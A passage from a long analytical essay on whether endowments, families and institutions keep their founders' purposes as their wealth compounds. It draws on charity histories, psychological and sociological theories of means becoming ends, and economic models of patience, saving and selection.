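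This was hardly value drift. O'Connor had been there from the start and chose the new purpose himself. Roosevelt was dead, but he might well have approved of helping disabled children, and the people who had given their dimes to fight polio had got their vaccine. It also isn't a clean example of a saving rule outliving a purpose, because the foundation was mainly good at raising money and spent heavily on patients. But it does show how an organisation can achieve its purpose and still have strong reasons to continue. Wendt tried to prevent this by telling her trustees to spend everything once a cure was within reach, but they will decide when that is.

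Not every organisation manages such a change. The Townsend Organization campaigned during the Depression for government pensions to revive the American economy. When the Depression ended, it turned to recreation for old people and supported itself by selling goods, but Sills records that its membership fell sharply.

A purpose can also become obsolete while the money for it accumulates. In the eighteenth century Thomas Betton left most of his estate to the Ironmongers' Company, a London guild. Half the income was to ransom British slaves in Turkey and Barbary (the North African coast), a quarter was for charity schools in and around London, and the rest was for needy members of the company. Eventually there were no more captives to ransom. Court papers reproduced on British History Online record the unspent ransom money in an "Accumulated Income Account". In 1833 a court officer advised keeping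 £7,000 of stock in case anyone was captured in future, and dividing the surplus income between charity schools and purposes connected with the company.

Betton's fund could grow so well because its purpose no longer required any spending. The accounts of Sir Robert Geffery's Almshouse Trust (2023) still list a Betton charity that gives grants to church schools in England and Wales, and another that pays pensions and helps people in need. Betton might well have accepted this, since he had chosen schools for part of the income himself. But if he most wanted to help people out of slavery, a proposal that the court rejected was closer to his purpose. It would have paid to educate people whom Britain had recently freed from slavery in its colonies.

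### Harvard and the Catholic Church

Harvard's founders wanted educated clergy. In *New England's First Fruits*, a pamphlet from the 1640s, the colonists wrote that they dreaded leaving "an illiterate ministry to the churches" after their current ministers died. John Harvard gave half his estate to the college. The college's 1650 charter, which the conservative Christian group WallBuilders reprints, already had broader aims, including advancing "all good Literature, Arts, and Sciences" and educating English and Indian youth in "Knowledge and Godliness".

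Harvard now trains far more people for business, law and medicine than for the ministry. Its endowment was worth $68 billion in June 2026 (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy*, 2026). Payments from the endowment made up 39% of the university's revenue that year, or about $2.6 billion, which was less than 5% of the endowment's value at the start of the year. The investments returned 27.1%, but the university smooths its payouts and will not increase them next year, partly because it faces a much higher tax on its investment income.

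The university's purpose changed even though donors have restricted the use of 80% of the roughly 15,000 funds in its endowment. If somebody endowed a chair of Greek in 1850, the university may still have to pay for it. But later donors wanted other things and gave more money, so the institution as a whole could change its purpose without any fund drifting. Enforcing the terms of each gift is therefore not enough to preserve the lineage's original purpose.

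How much of this the founders would have endorsed depends on how one reads them. The Aquila Report's *How Harvard Went From Calvinism to Unitarianism in 165 Years* quotes the historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who thought a learned clergy was the immediate need and the advancement of learning the broad purpose. On that reading, the founders could have welcomed the laboratories. But Morison adds that the college reminded its students that the object of their studies was a greater knowledge of God. The founders would have been much less happy about the change in theology, since strict Calvinists would have regarded a Unitarian Harvard as a disaster.

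The Catholic Church is a more doubtful case. The reader who commented on Dickens's essay cited it as an institution that had lasted by changing its values. The Church launched a crusade in the eleventh century and now promotes peace between religions. A historian might call this a change of purpose, but a Catholic can reply that the purpose was always to save souls and that only opinions about the means have changed. If so, the pope who preached the First Crusade might have accepted the modern Church after enough explanation, but there is no way to check.

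The Church is also a poor example of wealth that compounds undisturbed. Henry VIII took the lands of the English monasteries in the 1530s, and revolutionary France nationalised Church property in 1789. After such losses, the Church needed new gifts to rebuild its wealth, and its ability to attract them probably mattered more than any rule about reinvesting income.

### Why the saving rule is easier to pass on

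An auditor can check whether Wendt's trustees spent 1% of the capital with one division, but checking whether a grant served her purpose is much harder. If the trustees fund basic research on muscle proteins, they may be working toward the cure or indulging their own scientific interests, and an outsider would need to know a lot of biology to tell which. A new trustee can also follow the spending rule without caring about it, but one who doesn't care about the disease will probably choose worse research even while obeying the deed.

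The people who manage wealth often have their own reasons to save it. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle 2016), a law review article on foundations that limit their spending, cites studies in which foundation managers were motivated more by the size of the assets they controlled than by what those assets could achieve. Managers also favoured investing over giving because investment results were easier to measure. Doubling the endowment can help a manager's career whatever the foundation's purpose. In some cases this may turn saving into an end in itself, but a manager can also behave this way out of ordinary ambition.

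Contracts and laws also discourage foundations from spending. Galle finds that agreements between American foundations and their donors almost always prevent managers from spending more than a small part of a gift in any year. Donors get the full tax deduction when they give, even if the foundation won't spend the money for centuries, and the foundation pays little tax on its investment income in the meantime. In more than a dozen states, the law presumes that managers who spend more than about 7% of a fund's assets in a year have failed in their duty to preserve it. Using over 200,000 annual observations of private foundations, Galle finds that laws introduced in about a dozen states since 2006 have significantly slowed spending there.

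Federal law, by contrast, requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, so an American version of Wendt's fund couldn't legally spend only 1%. But foundations without recent gifts tend to stay close to the minimum, and Galle calculates that their investments have earned about twice as much as earlier studies funded by the foundation industry claimed. A board could satisfy both spending rules by spending 5% a year on concert halls, but it would be presumed to be failing in its duty if it spent 8% on Wendt's cure.

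The law also protects a donor's purposes, since managers must respect the donor's limits on how they use the money. State attorneys general are supposed to enforce these limits, but Galle says few do so vigorously. Galle wants foundations to spend faster and chooses evidence with that in mind, but the legal rules are a matter of record, and they make it easier for a board to keep saving than to start spending. The rules are also recent and mostly American, so they can't explain why an endowment would last for centuries elsewhere.

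### Fortunes that disappeared

Families are much worse at passing on a saving rule. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson cites the pattern of "rags to riches to rags in three generations", in which people who learn how to grow rich fail to pass the habit on to their grandchildren. He gives no figures for how common this is. He also points out that returns on investment have long been higher than economic growth, which is hard to explain if many organisations are able and willing to save for the distant future. One of his explanations is that groups learned to distrust large stores of wealth that their own members could steal, and instead put their efforts into winning converts, raising children and gaining prestige.

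Some fortunes disappear because they are divided among heirs, even when every heir is careful. Suppose an heiress earns 5% a year on her fortune and spends 2%, so that it grows by 3% a year and reaches 2.4 times its original size after thirty years. If she then divides it among three children, each starts with about 80% of what she started with. If each generation does the same, the family's total wealth keeps growing, but each heir starts with less than their parent did. A foundation avoids this because its trustees don't divide the capital among their successors.

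Some founders choose not to make their foundations permanent. The Atlantic Philanthropies chose to spend all its money. Galle wrote in 2016 that the Gates Foundation had reportedly committed to doing the same within fifty years of its founders' deaths, and Bill Gates has since set an earlier deadline of 2045. The industrialist John M. Olin made a similar choice in direct response to the Ford affair. According to Fleishman, Olin concluded that people who didn't share his principles would eventually take over his foundation, and he told his trustees to liquidate it within their working lives.

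Olin's decision affects what later historians can observe. If the founders with the most definite purposes are also the most afraid of drift, they will tend to close their foundations early. The foundations that remain will have had vaguer purposes from the start, or founders who didn't much mind what happened after they died. Historians will see many changes of purpose among them, but won't be able to tell how well a definite purpose would have lasted.

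A more general problem is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be studied. Harvard and the Ford Foundation are easy to study because they kept their endowments, while a college that spent its money in 1750 has no current records to examine. Foundations are also young, and Galle notes that few are more than a hundred years old.

The bias can make the rarer kind of change look like the more common one. Suppose founders set up 1,000 funds, each with a 2% chance per year of losing its saving rule and quickly running out of money, and a 0.5% chance per year of changing its purpose while continuing to save. After two centuries, about 18 funds are left. All of them still save, and 11 or 12 have changed their purpose. A historian who studied only those 18 would conclude that saving rules almost never fail and that purposes often change, even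 though in any given year a fund was four times as likely to lose its saving rule as its purpose.

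## How accumulation turns from a means into an end

After the polio vaccine, the March of Dimes chose another cause. A board with an endowment can instead lose its purpose and never choose another. Suppose Clara Wendt's trustees stop believing that anyone will cure her muscle disease, fail to agree on anything else to fund, and keep reinvesting the money. At first they think they are waiting for a good idea. A few decades later, the board treats growth as the default, and a trustee who proposes a large grant has to explain why the fund should shrink.

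These trustees may save out of habit or respect for the deed, or because they would lose their jobs if they stopped, so they are not necessarily pure accumulators. John Stuart Mill, Gordon Allport, Robert Merton and Max Weber described how a means can turn into an end, but they gave different causes, and under some of those causes nobody would want wealth.

### The love of money

According to Mill's *Utilitarianism*, money starts out no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it only for what it buys. But it helps to satisfy so many desires that people come to associate it with pleasure, and eventually the thought of having it pleases them directly. Many then want to own money more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing as their desires for the things it buys fade. An old man with little appetite left for food or travel may care more about his bank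 balance than he did at thirty.

Mill held that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he described the miser's money as having become part of his happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objected that this was a plain contradiction, since people who want money for itself want something other than pleasure. Moore was attacking Mill's ethics and didn't need to deny that misers exist, but the dispute affects who counts as a pure accumulator. Suppose someone offers a miser a drug that would make him just as happy without his gold. If he takes it, he valued the gold only as a means to a feeling, but if he refuses because he would lose the gold, he is a pure accumulator.

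Mill also thought that people can keep pursuing something after they stop wanting it. They begin because they want the result, repeat the action until it becomes a habit, and then continue from habit alone. A trustee who has approved the reinvestment of 99% of the capital at forty annual meetings may approve it at the next one without taking pleasure in the size of the fund. That trustee isn't a miser, and a good argument for spending might be enough to change their vote.

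Mill's evidence was what people notice in themselves and others. His account of association would be hard to defend if the keenest hoarders had never enjoyed spending money, or if they lost interest in money as soon as they felt secure.

### Motives that outlive their causes

The psychologist Gordon Allport made this into a general theory. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, much as a tree no longer depends on the seed it came from. In one of his examples, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A miser may have learned thrift when he was desperately poor, but he grows more miserly long after the danger has passed. Allport also described a businessman, secure for years, who ruins his health and sometimes his fortune to carry on with his plans.

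William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected that if practice can turn a means into a motive, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet hardly anyone gets dressed because they enjoy it. Allport replied that only unfinished activities become motives in this way. A child who is learning to dress does it for its own sake and loses interest once it is easy. In his view, science and art continue to motivate people because nobody ever completes them.

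If Allport was right, wealth is unusually well suited to becoming an end, because a fortune can always be larger. Once doctors can cure Wendt's disease, a trustee who cares about the disease will have nothing left to strive for, but one who cares about the size of the fund can still try to increase it. The philosopher Nick Land goes much further, claiming that all final values are exaggerated instrumental ones.

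Allport's experimental evidence is weaker than his examples. Rats that learned a habit only because they were hungry often performed it when they were full, and others kept using a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. These results show that behaviour can outlast the reason for it, but the rats had probably not come to value the long path for its own sake. The workers may have feared what the foreman would think if they slowed down, and the miser may still be afraid of poverty. A better test would be to find people who had lost every other reason to accumulate, including company and praise, and see whether they stopped.

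### Rules that become sacred

In organisations, people can become attached to a rule without caring much about what it produces. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, called this the displacement of goals and traced it to how bureaucracies get reliable work from their staff. An office needs its officials to follow the rules even when they are bored or in a hurry, so it encourages somewhat more devotion to rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward careful officials, and colleagues who have spent their careers together defend their shared routines. The officials then come to treat the rules as right in themselves and apply them even to cases nobody foresaw, which defeats the rules' purpose.

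Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of residence in the United States. He had travelled on an American ship to an American-built base, but the officials would not treat that part of Antarctica as American soil. This may be a poor example, since the officials also said they had no authority to decide a question of international law. They could have cared about the purpose of the residence rule and still given the same answer.

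The theory fits Wendt's fund quite well. Her trustees would spend 1% every year but would never have practised spending everything, so a board that came to revere its routine might find reasons why the cure was not yet close enough. But this board would be attached to the rule and might not want wealth. If a change in the law let the fund grow faster by spending only 0.5%, a pure accumulator would welcome it, while Merton's official would keep spending 1%.

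In an earlier essay, *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton described the extreme case of a group that has forgotten its original purposes and clings to its customs almost obsessively. He thought such a group would be stable but would resist any change. That kind of stability may not help a fund that needs to adapt its investments over several centuries.

Merton did not measure any of this, and he left open whether bureaucracies make people rigid or attract people who are already rigid. His account would fail if officials with secure careers and strict rules abandoned a rule as readily as anyone else once they saw that it defeated its purpose. It would also be much weaker if offices without those career rewards were just as rigid.

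### Saving without the faith

*The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Weber, 1905) describes a similar change across whole societies. The English Puritan minister Richard Baxter taught that God gave everyone a calling, that wasting time was the deadliest of sins, and that a believer who passed up a lawful chance of greater profit was refusing to be God's steward. Baxter and other Puritans also condemned luxury and the pursuit of riches for their own sake. A devout merchant therefore had a duty to earn and very few acceptable ways to spend, so his capital grew almost as a by-product.

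Weber thought the religious roots then slowly died while the economic virtues survived. He illustrated the resulting spirit with Benjamin Franklin's advice that time is money, which suited him because it had no direct connection with religion. He believed that by his own day the economy no longer needed even the inherited sense of duty. "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so", he wrote. He added that in the United States the pursuit of wealth often took on the character of sport.

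People who save out of inherited duty, because they have no choice, or because they enjoy building wealth would all keep a fortune growing, but only the last group much resembles pure accumulators. For example, a manager whose firm would fail if he stopped reinvesting its profits may dislike money and long to retire.

Some of Weber's best evidence also points the other way. He quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion makes people rich by making them industrious and frugal, and that riches then destroy the religion. But Wesley expected rich Methodists to give in to "the desire of the flesh" as well as to pride, which suggests that they would start spending. Weber concedes that the wealthy, even among the Quakers, often abandoned the old ideals, and that monks had the same trouble when their monasteries grew rich. Many of these people probably gave up the saving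 rule along with the faith.

### Growth and motive

Weber made a claim about economic growth and a claim about motives, and later researchers have mostly tested the first. He admitted that he could not show statistically how much Puritan restraint had added to the stock of capital.

In a 2009 paper, Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann compared the counties of late nineteenth-century Prussia. Protestant counties were more prosperous, but their people were also better educated, because Luther had wanted every Christian to read the Bible. Prosperous counties might have been more likely to become Protestant in the first place, so the two economists used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where the Reformation began. Distance helps to predict which counties became Protestant, because the Reformation spread outward from the town, and they argued that distance had no other effect on how rich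 those counties were. They concluded that literacy could account for most of the Protestant advantage, so a special attitude to work and saving would explain little of it.

In a 2015 paper, Davide Cantoni followed the populations of 272 cities in the German lands of the Holy Roman Empire from 1300 to 1900 and found that Protestant cities had grown no faster than Catholic ones. This doesn't flatly contradict the Prussian result, which concerned county prosperity in the 1870s rather than city populations over six centuries. But neither paper gives much support to Weber's claim about growth.

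Weber might have replied that most German Protestants were Lutherans. His argument relied mainly on Calvinists and English Puritans, and he thought Lutherans saw a calling as a fate to accept, which gave them less reason to pursue profit. The German evidence therefore tests his theory where he expected Protestantism to have a weaker effect.

Neither paper does much to test the claim about motives, either. The grandson of a Puritan merchant might have kept the family's thrift without its faith and lent his savings to a Catholic town, helping a Catholic economy grow. Or Protestant cities could have boomed because their people could read, while every merchant in them remained devout. To test whether motives changed, a historian would need letters, wills and account books from the same families over several generations, including families that went bankrupt. If thrift usually disappeared within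 a generation after the faith did, Weber would be wrong about what survived. His own evidence is largely sermons and pastoral advice, which show what ministers wanted their congregations to do.

### Wealth in the utility function

Economists represent a taste for wealth by including wealth in the utility function, the formula that measures how much an owner benefits from a plan. Usually the benefit in each year is u(c), where c is what the owner spends. With a direct taste for wealth, it is u(c) + v(w), where w is the owner's wealth and v(w) is the benefit of simply having it.

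As before, saving a dollar for a year gains the owner r − δ, but now she also enjoys owning it in the meantime. Another dollar of wealth is worth v′(w) to her, and another dollar of spending would have been worth u′(c). Dividing the first by the second expresses the enjoyment as a yearly return on the dollar, which she can add to the interest. She then gains r − δ + v′(w)/u′(c) by waiting, and her planned spending grows at

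g = (r − δ + v′(w)/u′(c)) / η

where η again measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. The formula follows from the general conditions for saving in *An Economical Business-Cycle Model* (2019). Michaillat and Saez (2019), in *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function*, call the added term the "hedonic returns" on wealth. A hedonic return of 2% exactly cancels two percentage points of impatience, so a very impatient person can still save a great deal if she likes being rich.

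This makes it hard to infer an owner's motive from her saving. If each doubling of spending always adds the same benefit, and each doubling of wealth adds φ times as much, the best plan is to spend a share δ/(1 + φ) of wealth each year. A patient owner with a δ of 1% and no taste for wealth spends 1%. An owner with a δ of 3% and a φ of 2 also spends 1%, because her taste for wealth offsets her greater impatience. With a return of 5%, both fortunes grow by 4% a year. A different return wouldn't help to tell the two owners apart, since the share each spends doesn't depend on r.

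Other assumptions do give different behaviour. In Michaillat and Saez's model, households enjoy having more wealth than their neighbours because it brings status. They get this benefit now, so they react less to future interest rates than people who save only to spend later. To support this assumption, Michaillat and Saez quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of the rich before the First World War that "the virtue of the cake was that it was never to be consumed". They also cite brain scans in which winning money activated reward areas much as food and drugs do. But people who valued money only for what it buys might well show the same response, since winning money lets them buy more.

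### Why the rich keep saving

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, looked for behaviour that could distinguish between motives for saving. If people save only to spend later in life, they should use up their wealth before they die or exchange it for annuities, which pay an income until death. American households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in that form on average, counting their homes and Social Security, but the richest 1% held only 10%. The old and very rich also showed no clear sign of running down their fortunes. Greater patience didn't explain how much they had, because a standard model of saving for retirement and emergencies produced far less wealth than the richest 1% held, even with impatience set to zero.

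The rich also didn't seem to be saving mainly for their children. Only 4% of the richest households put leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving, and eight wealthy people in a focus group discussed their saving for three hours without mentioning inheritance. Among the rich elderly, essentially none of those without children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with 23% of those with children. However, the childless group was very small, and people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they are saving so their children will be rich.

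Carroll's explanation is that people eventually run out of things they want to buy. At a 10% return, Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that don't last just to stop getting richer. Even a mild liking for wealth would then keep him saving. In Carroll's simplest example, someone with lifetime resources of 1 unit spends everything, someone with 10 units keeps about 71% and someone with 100 about 90%. All three have the same tastes, so on this account ordinary people would behave like the rich if they had the money.

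Carroll argues that the rich may save out of love of wealth, pleasure in doing a job well, desire for power or a wish to endow a large foundation, and that these motives all have almost the same effect on saving. An economist can therefore predict saving without knowing the motive, but Carroll's evidence cannot distinguish a pure accumulator from Clara Wendt. Such models are also flexible, which is another reason for caution. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* presents one that includes saving for old age and saving for heirs as special cases, so it should fit the facts at least as well as either.

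Other economists explain the same pattern without assuming a love of wealth. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, agree that Americans with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. But their data favoured explanations based on saving for emergencies and for heirs, and did not support theories in which the rich are more patient or have tastes like those in Carroll's model. They had to infer lifetime income from indirect measures, and Carroll's evidence about the childless counts against the part of their explanation that relies on heirs.

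More recent evidence confirms the pattern in America. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compared the wealth of households aged 48 to 62, including pensions, with their lifetime earnings. The ratio was about 0.25 for most of the bottom 60% of earners and 1.01 for the top 2%. Without unrealised capital gains, the top figure fell to 0.71, still more than three times the figure for the bottom 60%. In Norway, however, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues had found that the rich saved a larger share of their income only because their assets rose in price. Llanes and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the Norwegian study ranking households by wealth instead of lifetime earnings.

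None of this shows that anyone's motive changed. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, shows that people with a stronger taste for wealth spend less and give away less while they are alive, so they end up owning more. Any group of rich people will therefore include many who love money, even if they loved it just as much before they were rich. To see whether a means turns into an end, researchers would have to start following people before they were rich and ask them repeatedly what they wanted the money for.

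### Can the change be undone?

A holder who has come to want wealth for its own sake has little reason to stop. Bostrom's argument that agents should protect their final goals applies to misers too, since a miser who came to care about a worthy cause would probably end up with less money. According to Allport's theory, the striving also never reaches a natural end. In an institution, the people whose careers depend on a growing endowment will also hire their successors.

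But heirs don't automatically acquire the experiences that made their parents value money. A miser who learned thrift in a famine may have a daughter who has never been hungry and would rather build a hospital. Mill's association or Allport's autonomous motive lasts through a lineage only if each generation develops it again or learns it from the one before. Merton's rules are easier to pass on, because a new official can learn them in a week, but a court can change them, as one did when it found new uses for the ransom money that the Ironmongers' Company had been accumulating.

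A person may also come to value accumulation for its own sake and later stop. Carroll recounts that Andrew Carnegie promised himself he would retire when he reached a certain level of wealth, but kept going after he reached it. He later gave away more than 90% of his fortune. He may have loved accumulation for a time, or he may have meant to give the money away all along. An observer with only the accounts from his working life could not have told which.

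Religious movements can renew a purpose too. Weber compared Methodism to the reforms that repeatedly restored discipline in the monasteries, and he did not rule out "entirely new prophets" in the future. But such a revival does not necessarily change what happens to the idle money. In Trammell's example of the medieval orders, the reformers left the wealth behind.

The process that erodes one purpose can also create another. Allport described a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears what the neighbours will think, but comes to love the child through years of care. A trustee hired for her skill with bonds might likewise come to care about the patients after reading their letters for twenty years. Grant-making can also become an end in itself, since some foundation staff surely enjoy giving money away whether or not it does much good.

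Pure accumulators could still be common even if nothing made their condition permanent. Suppose that each year 0.5% of the lineages with a purpose lose it and become pure accumulators, while 2% of the pure accumulators acquire a purpose. If no lineage ends, the proportion of pure accumulators settles at one-fifth, where equal numbers move in each direction. If only 0.1% acquire a purpose each year, it settles at about five-sixths. Nobody has measured either rate, and the second would be especially hard to estimate because people who run a fund with no purpose rarely say so.

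Giving the fund a purpose again would not restore Wendt's original one. The people who revive an idle fund will choose from the causes that matter to them at the time, and by then they may know of her disease only because the deed mentions it.

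## What selection on wealth can and cannot distinguish

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that long competition should favour patient holders of wealth without favouring any particular purpose. Many people expect it to favour greed, because lineages that spend nothing should end up owning almost everything if others spend part of their wealth on cures or concert halls. Christiano thought this was mostly wrong, because someone who cares enough about the distant future has as much reason to reinvest as a miser does.

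### Christiano's argument

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first agent started creating happy people at once, the rival would take everything else, so it would do better to gather resources as quickly as the rival, or join others in stopping it, and spend later. If both agents can plan that far ahead, they will expand in much the same way, and we won't be able to tell them apart by their growth.

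Christiano concludes that natural selection favors patience. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Those who care about what the government will look like in a century will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs on this year's disputes. He expects that after a thousand years of this, most influence will lie with values that were already concerned with the distant future at the start.

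History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, few animals or organisations work backwards from a distant goal to decide what to do today. Animals multiply by following their appetites, without planning to. Organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand easily, while those that value something else find it hard to expand merely because it would be useful, and often compromise their values when they try. Second, the values of families and foundations drift, so selection can act only on traits that pass reliably to the next generation. Christiano thought machine intelligences might change this if their makers could choose the values of their successors directly.

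The point about organisations is an important concession. Selection is neutral between values only among holders who can expand for instrumental reasons. Where holders can't do that, valuing growth for its own sake is an advantage. Clara Wendt's trustees need very little foresight, though, because her deed obliges them to reinvest 99% of the capital whether or not they could have worked out the reason for doing so.

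Christiano expected selfish desires to lose influence because they mostly concern the near future, and he thought the long-term preferences that remained would be fairly altruistic. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics care about the distant future too. This seems right, and it follows from Christiano's own argument. If selection doesn't distinguish between patient people's purposes, it won't favour altruistic ones.

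### Who survives in a market

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied since the early 1990s which traders survive when they compete for a very long time. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes an economy with one good, in which traders differ in their patience, their beliefs and their payoff functions, which measure how much they benefit from consuming. In the simplest example, each year is one of two kinds, say wet or dry, and traders can buy one security that pays out only in wet years and another that pays out only in dry years. Every year, each trader consumes a fixed share of their wealth, larger for less patient traders, and divides the rest between the two securities according to how likely they think each kind of year is. Traders who put more on the outcome that occurs gain wealth from the others.

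Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A trader who thinks 60% of years are wet falls behind one who knows the true odds by about 2% a year on average. Impatience also makes a trader fall behind, so Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index. With yearly trading, the index is minus δ, minus the yearly loss from the trader's errors. They prove that anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. A trader with a δ of 1% who makes this mistake about the weather has an index of about −3%, and will therefore outlast a perfect forecaster with a δ of 4%, whose index is −4%. Market prices will end up reflecting the mistake. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, sum up this work by saying that evolution "favors the patient over the smart".

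The index doesn't include payoff functions. The model includes how much traders consume, but not what they consume it for. If two traders have the same patience and the same beliefs, market events don't change the balance between them. In the simple case where every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, their relative wealth stays constant forever.

These results require complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits or at least does not grow too fast. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, show that payoff functions can affect survival when markets are incomplete. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that markets eliminate bad forecasters if either endowments or people's relative aversion to risk is bounded, but that this result cannot be extended much further.

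Payoff functions matter again if the economy grows. Let η measure how quickly extra spending loses its value. With a return of 5% and a δ of 1%, a founder's fund grows by 4% a year if η is 1 and by 2% if η is 2. If both funds start at the same size, the first is about seven times as large as the second after a century. In an economy that cannot grow, this advantage disappears, because the return falls until it equals the δ of the most patient holders, and their wealth then stops growing whatever their η.

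A holder's η may well depend on its purpose. Someone who wants to maintain a single chapel has little use for a second million dollars, while someone who wants to relieve as much poverty as possible can use it almost as well as the first. A growing economy could therefore favour purposes for which additional money remains nearly as useful. Many kinds of charity are among these, and the love of money may be too.

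The impatient traders in Blume and Easley's model also have an income that never stops. They vanish anyway, because they sell their future income to consume more now. Real workers can't sell all their future wages, and bankruptcy releases many people from their debts, so in practice the impatient would probably keep something.

### Seven centuries of interest rates

If patient people have been gaining on everyone else for centuries, interest rates should have fallen, because patient people will lend at lower rates. Stefanski and Trew (2023) argue in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* that this happened. Real interest rates around the world fell from about 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today, and the return on English land fell from about 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2%. In the standard model with an η of 1, the interest rate equals the growth rate of consumption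 plus δ. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up, so in this model the decline must have come from a lower δ.

A population can become more patient without any individual becoming more patient. In Stefanski and Trew's model, children inherit their parents' patience, and patient parents have more children because children are partly an investment in the future. Impatient families borrow from patient ones and sell them their capital. Frank Ramsey guessed in 1928 that such an economy would end with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Stefanski and Trew take the present spread of patience from experiments and surveys, and use the model to infer the spread in 1300. In that year, about 90% of people belong to families that discount the future by roughly 9% a year or more. By 1600, a more patient group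 makes up over 90% of the population.

In the basic version of Stefanski and Trew's model, the interest rate falls by nine percentage points between 1300 and 2000, compared with nearly eleven in the historical data. When they removed selection by running the model with only one kind of family, the rate fell by less than two points. When they added economic growth and longer lives, the full model still produced a fall of six to eight points. Selection accounts for 53% to 116% of the historical decline, depending on the version of the model and how they measure the decline. The share can exceed 100% because growth was pushing rates up.

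The link between patience and number of children is the weakest part of the evidence. Stefanski and Trew cite a study of families in Bangladesh and one of women in Indian villages, and they analyze a German survey in which people rated their own patience. None of this shows how medieval families behaved. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer men left more surviving children, but a man can be rich without being patient. Safer lending could also have lowered interest rates, although Stefanski and Trew concluded that long-run changes in risk do not fit the pattern.

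If the model is right, selection has been making people more patient for at least seven hundred years. But every family in it wants the same things, consumption and children, so the fall in interest rates is no evidence about which purposes patient people came to have.

### Where impatience survives

Natural selection has worked on human genes for much longer than seven centuries, and people are still not very patient. Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* explains this by kinship. Suppose a mother can give something up to benefit her daughter one generation later, when the daughter is the age her mother is now. The daughter has a one-in-two chance of carrying a rare gene that leads her mother to make such sacrifices, so the gene will spread only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. Doubling over a generation of 28.9 years requires a return of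 (ln 2)/28.9, or 2.4% a year, and Rogers predicts a long-term interest rate of about that when the population is stable. This reason to discount a later benefit disappears if the mother will receive it herself.

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, dispute the calculation. By the same reasoning, a mother of 25 who invests for her newborn's twenty-fifth year should discount at 2.8%, and a mother of 30 who invests for her newborn's thirtieth year should discount at 2.3%, so one interest rate cannot suit both. In the simplest biological model, people discount at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Robson and colleagues find that sexual reproduction may make people more patient than that. It leads parents to protect their own survival at their children's expense, and adults who live longer have more reason to wait.

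The halving in Rogers's argument resembles purpose drift, because a daughter may not carry the gene just as a successor may not be loyal. A founder who fears drift discounts the future for much the same reason. But a trust can pass its whole deed to each new board. If evolution had left people with a δ of 2.4%, a fund that acted on a δ of 1% could still outgrow them. With a return of 5% and an η of 1, the fund would be nearly 900 times as rich after five centuries as a family that started with the same wealth.

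Patience can also make a holder easier to exploit. Levine and colleagues imagine farmers who grow wheat and sheriffs who extort it from them. A sheriff sees how patient a farmer is, invests in the means of punishment and demands a payment. The farmer then decides how much to sow and whether to pay. Any punishment comes one period after the payment is due. If the sheriff can threaten to destroy ten bushels, a farmer who values wheat next period as much as wheat now will pay up to ten bushels to prevent it, while one who values it half as much will pay up to five. The sheriff therefore demands less from the impatient farmer and invests less in threatening him.

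Impatient farmers still sow less and harvest less. They do better than patient farmers when sheriffs are common, because smaller payments then outweigh smaller harvests, and worse when sheriffs are rare. Under some conditions, impatient farmers persist as a stable share of the population. Sheriffs evolve toward greater patience, since patient sheriffs invest more in threats and collect more. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evolving to the Impatience Trap*, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2011) point out that society would gain from the reverse, with patient farmers who sow a lot and impatient sheriffs who never arm themselves.

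Impatience would lose its advantage if punishment were immediate, or if sheriffs had to invest and make their demands without knowing how patient each farmer was. But a large endowment is in much the same position as the farmer. Its deed and accounts may be public, so a government may be able to tell how patient it is. Its trustees would care about a threat to close it in twenty years, while a foundation that plans to spend everything within five years could ignore the threat.

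A patient miser would be just as vulnerable to this kind of extortion as a patient philanthropist. Extortion can shrink or even reverse the advantage of patience, but it doesn't favor one purpose over another.

### A model with two inherited traits

In a simple model of patience and purpose, every holder of wealth has a saving rule and a purpose, and passes both imperfectly to its successors. Patient wealth grows faster than impatient wealth by s a year. For example, s is 1% if both earn the same return but patient holders spend 1% of their wealth each year and impatient ones spend 2%. Patient holders lose their saving rule at a yearly rate m, and in this model they never recover it.

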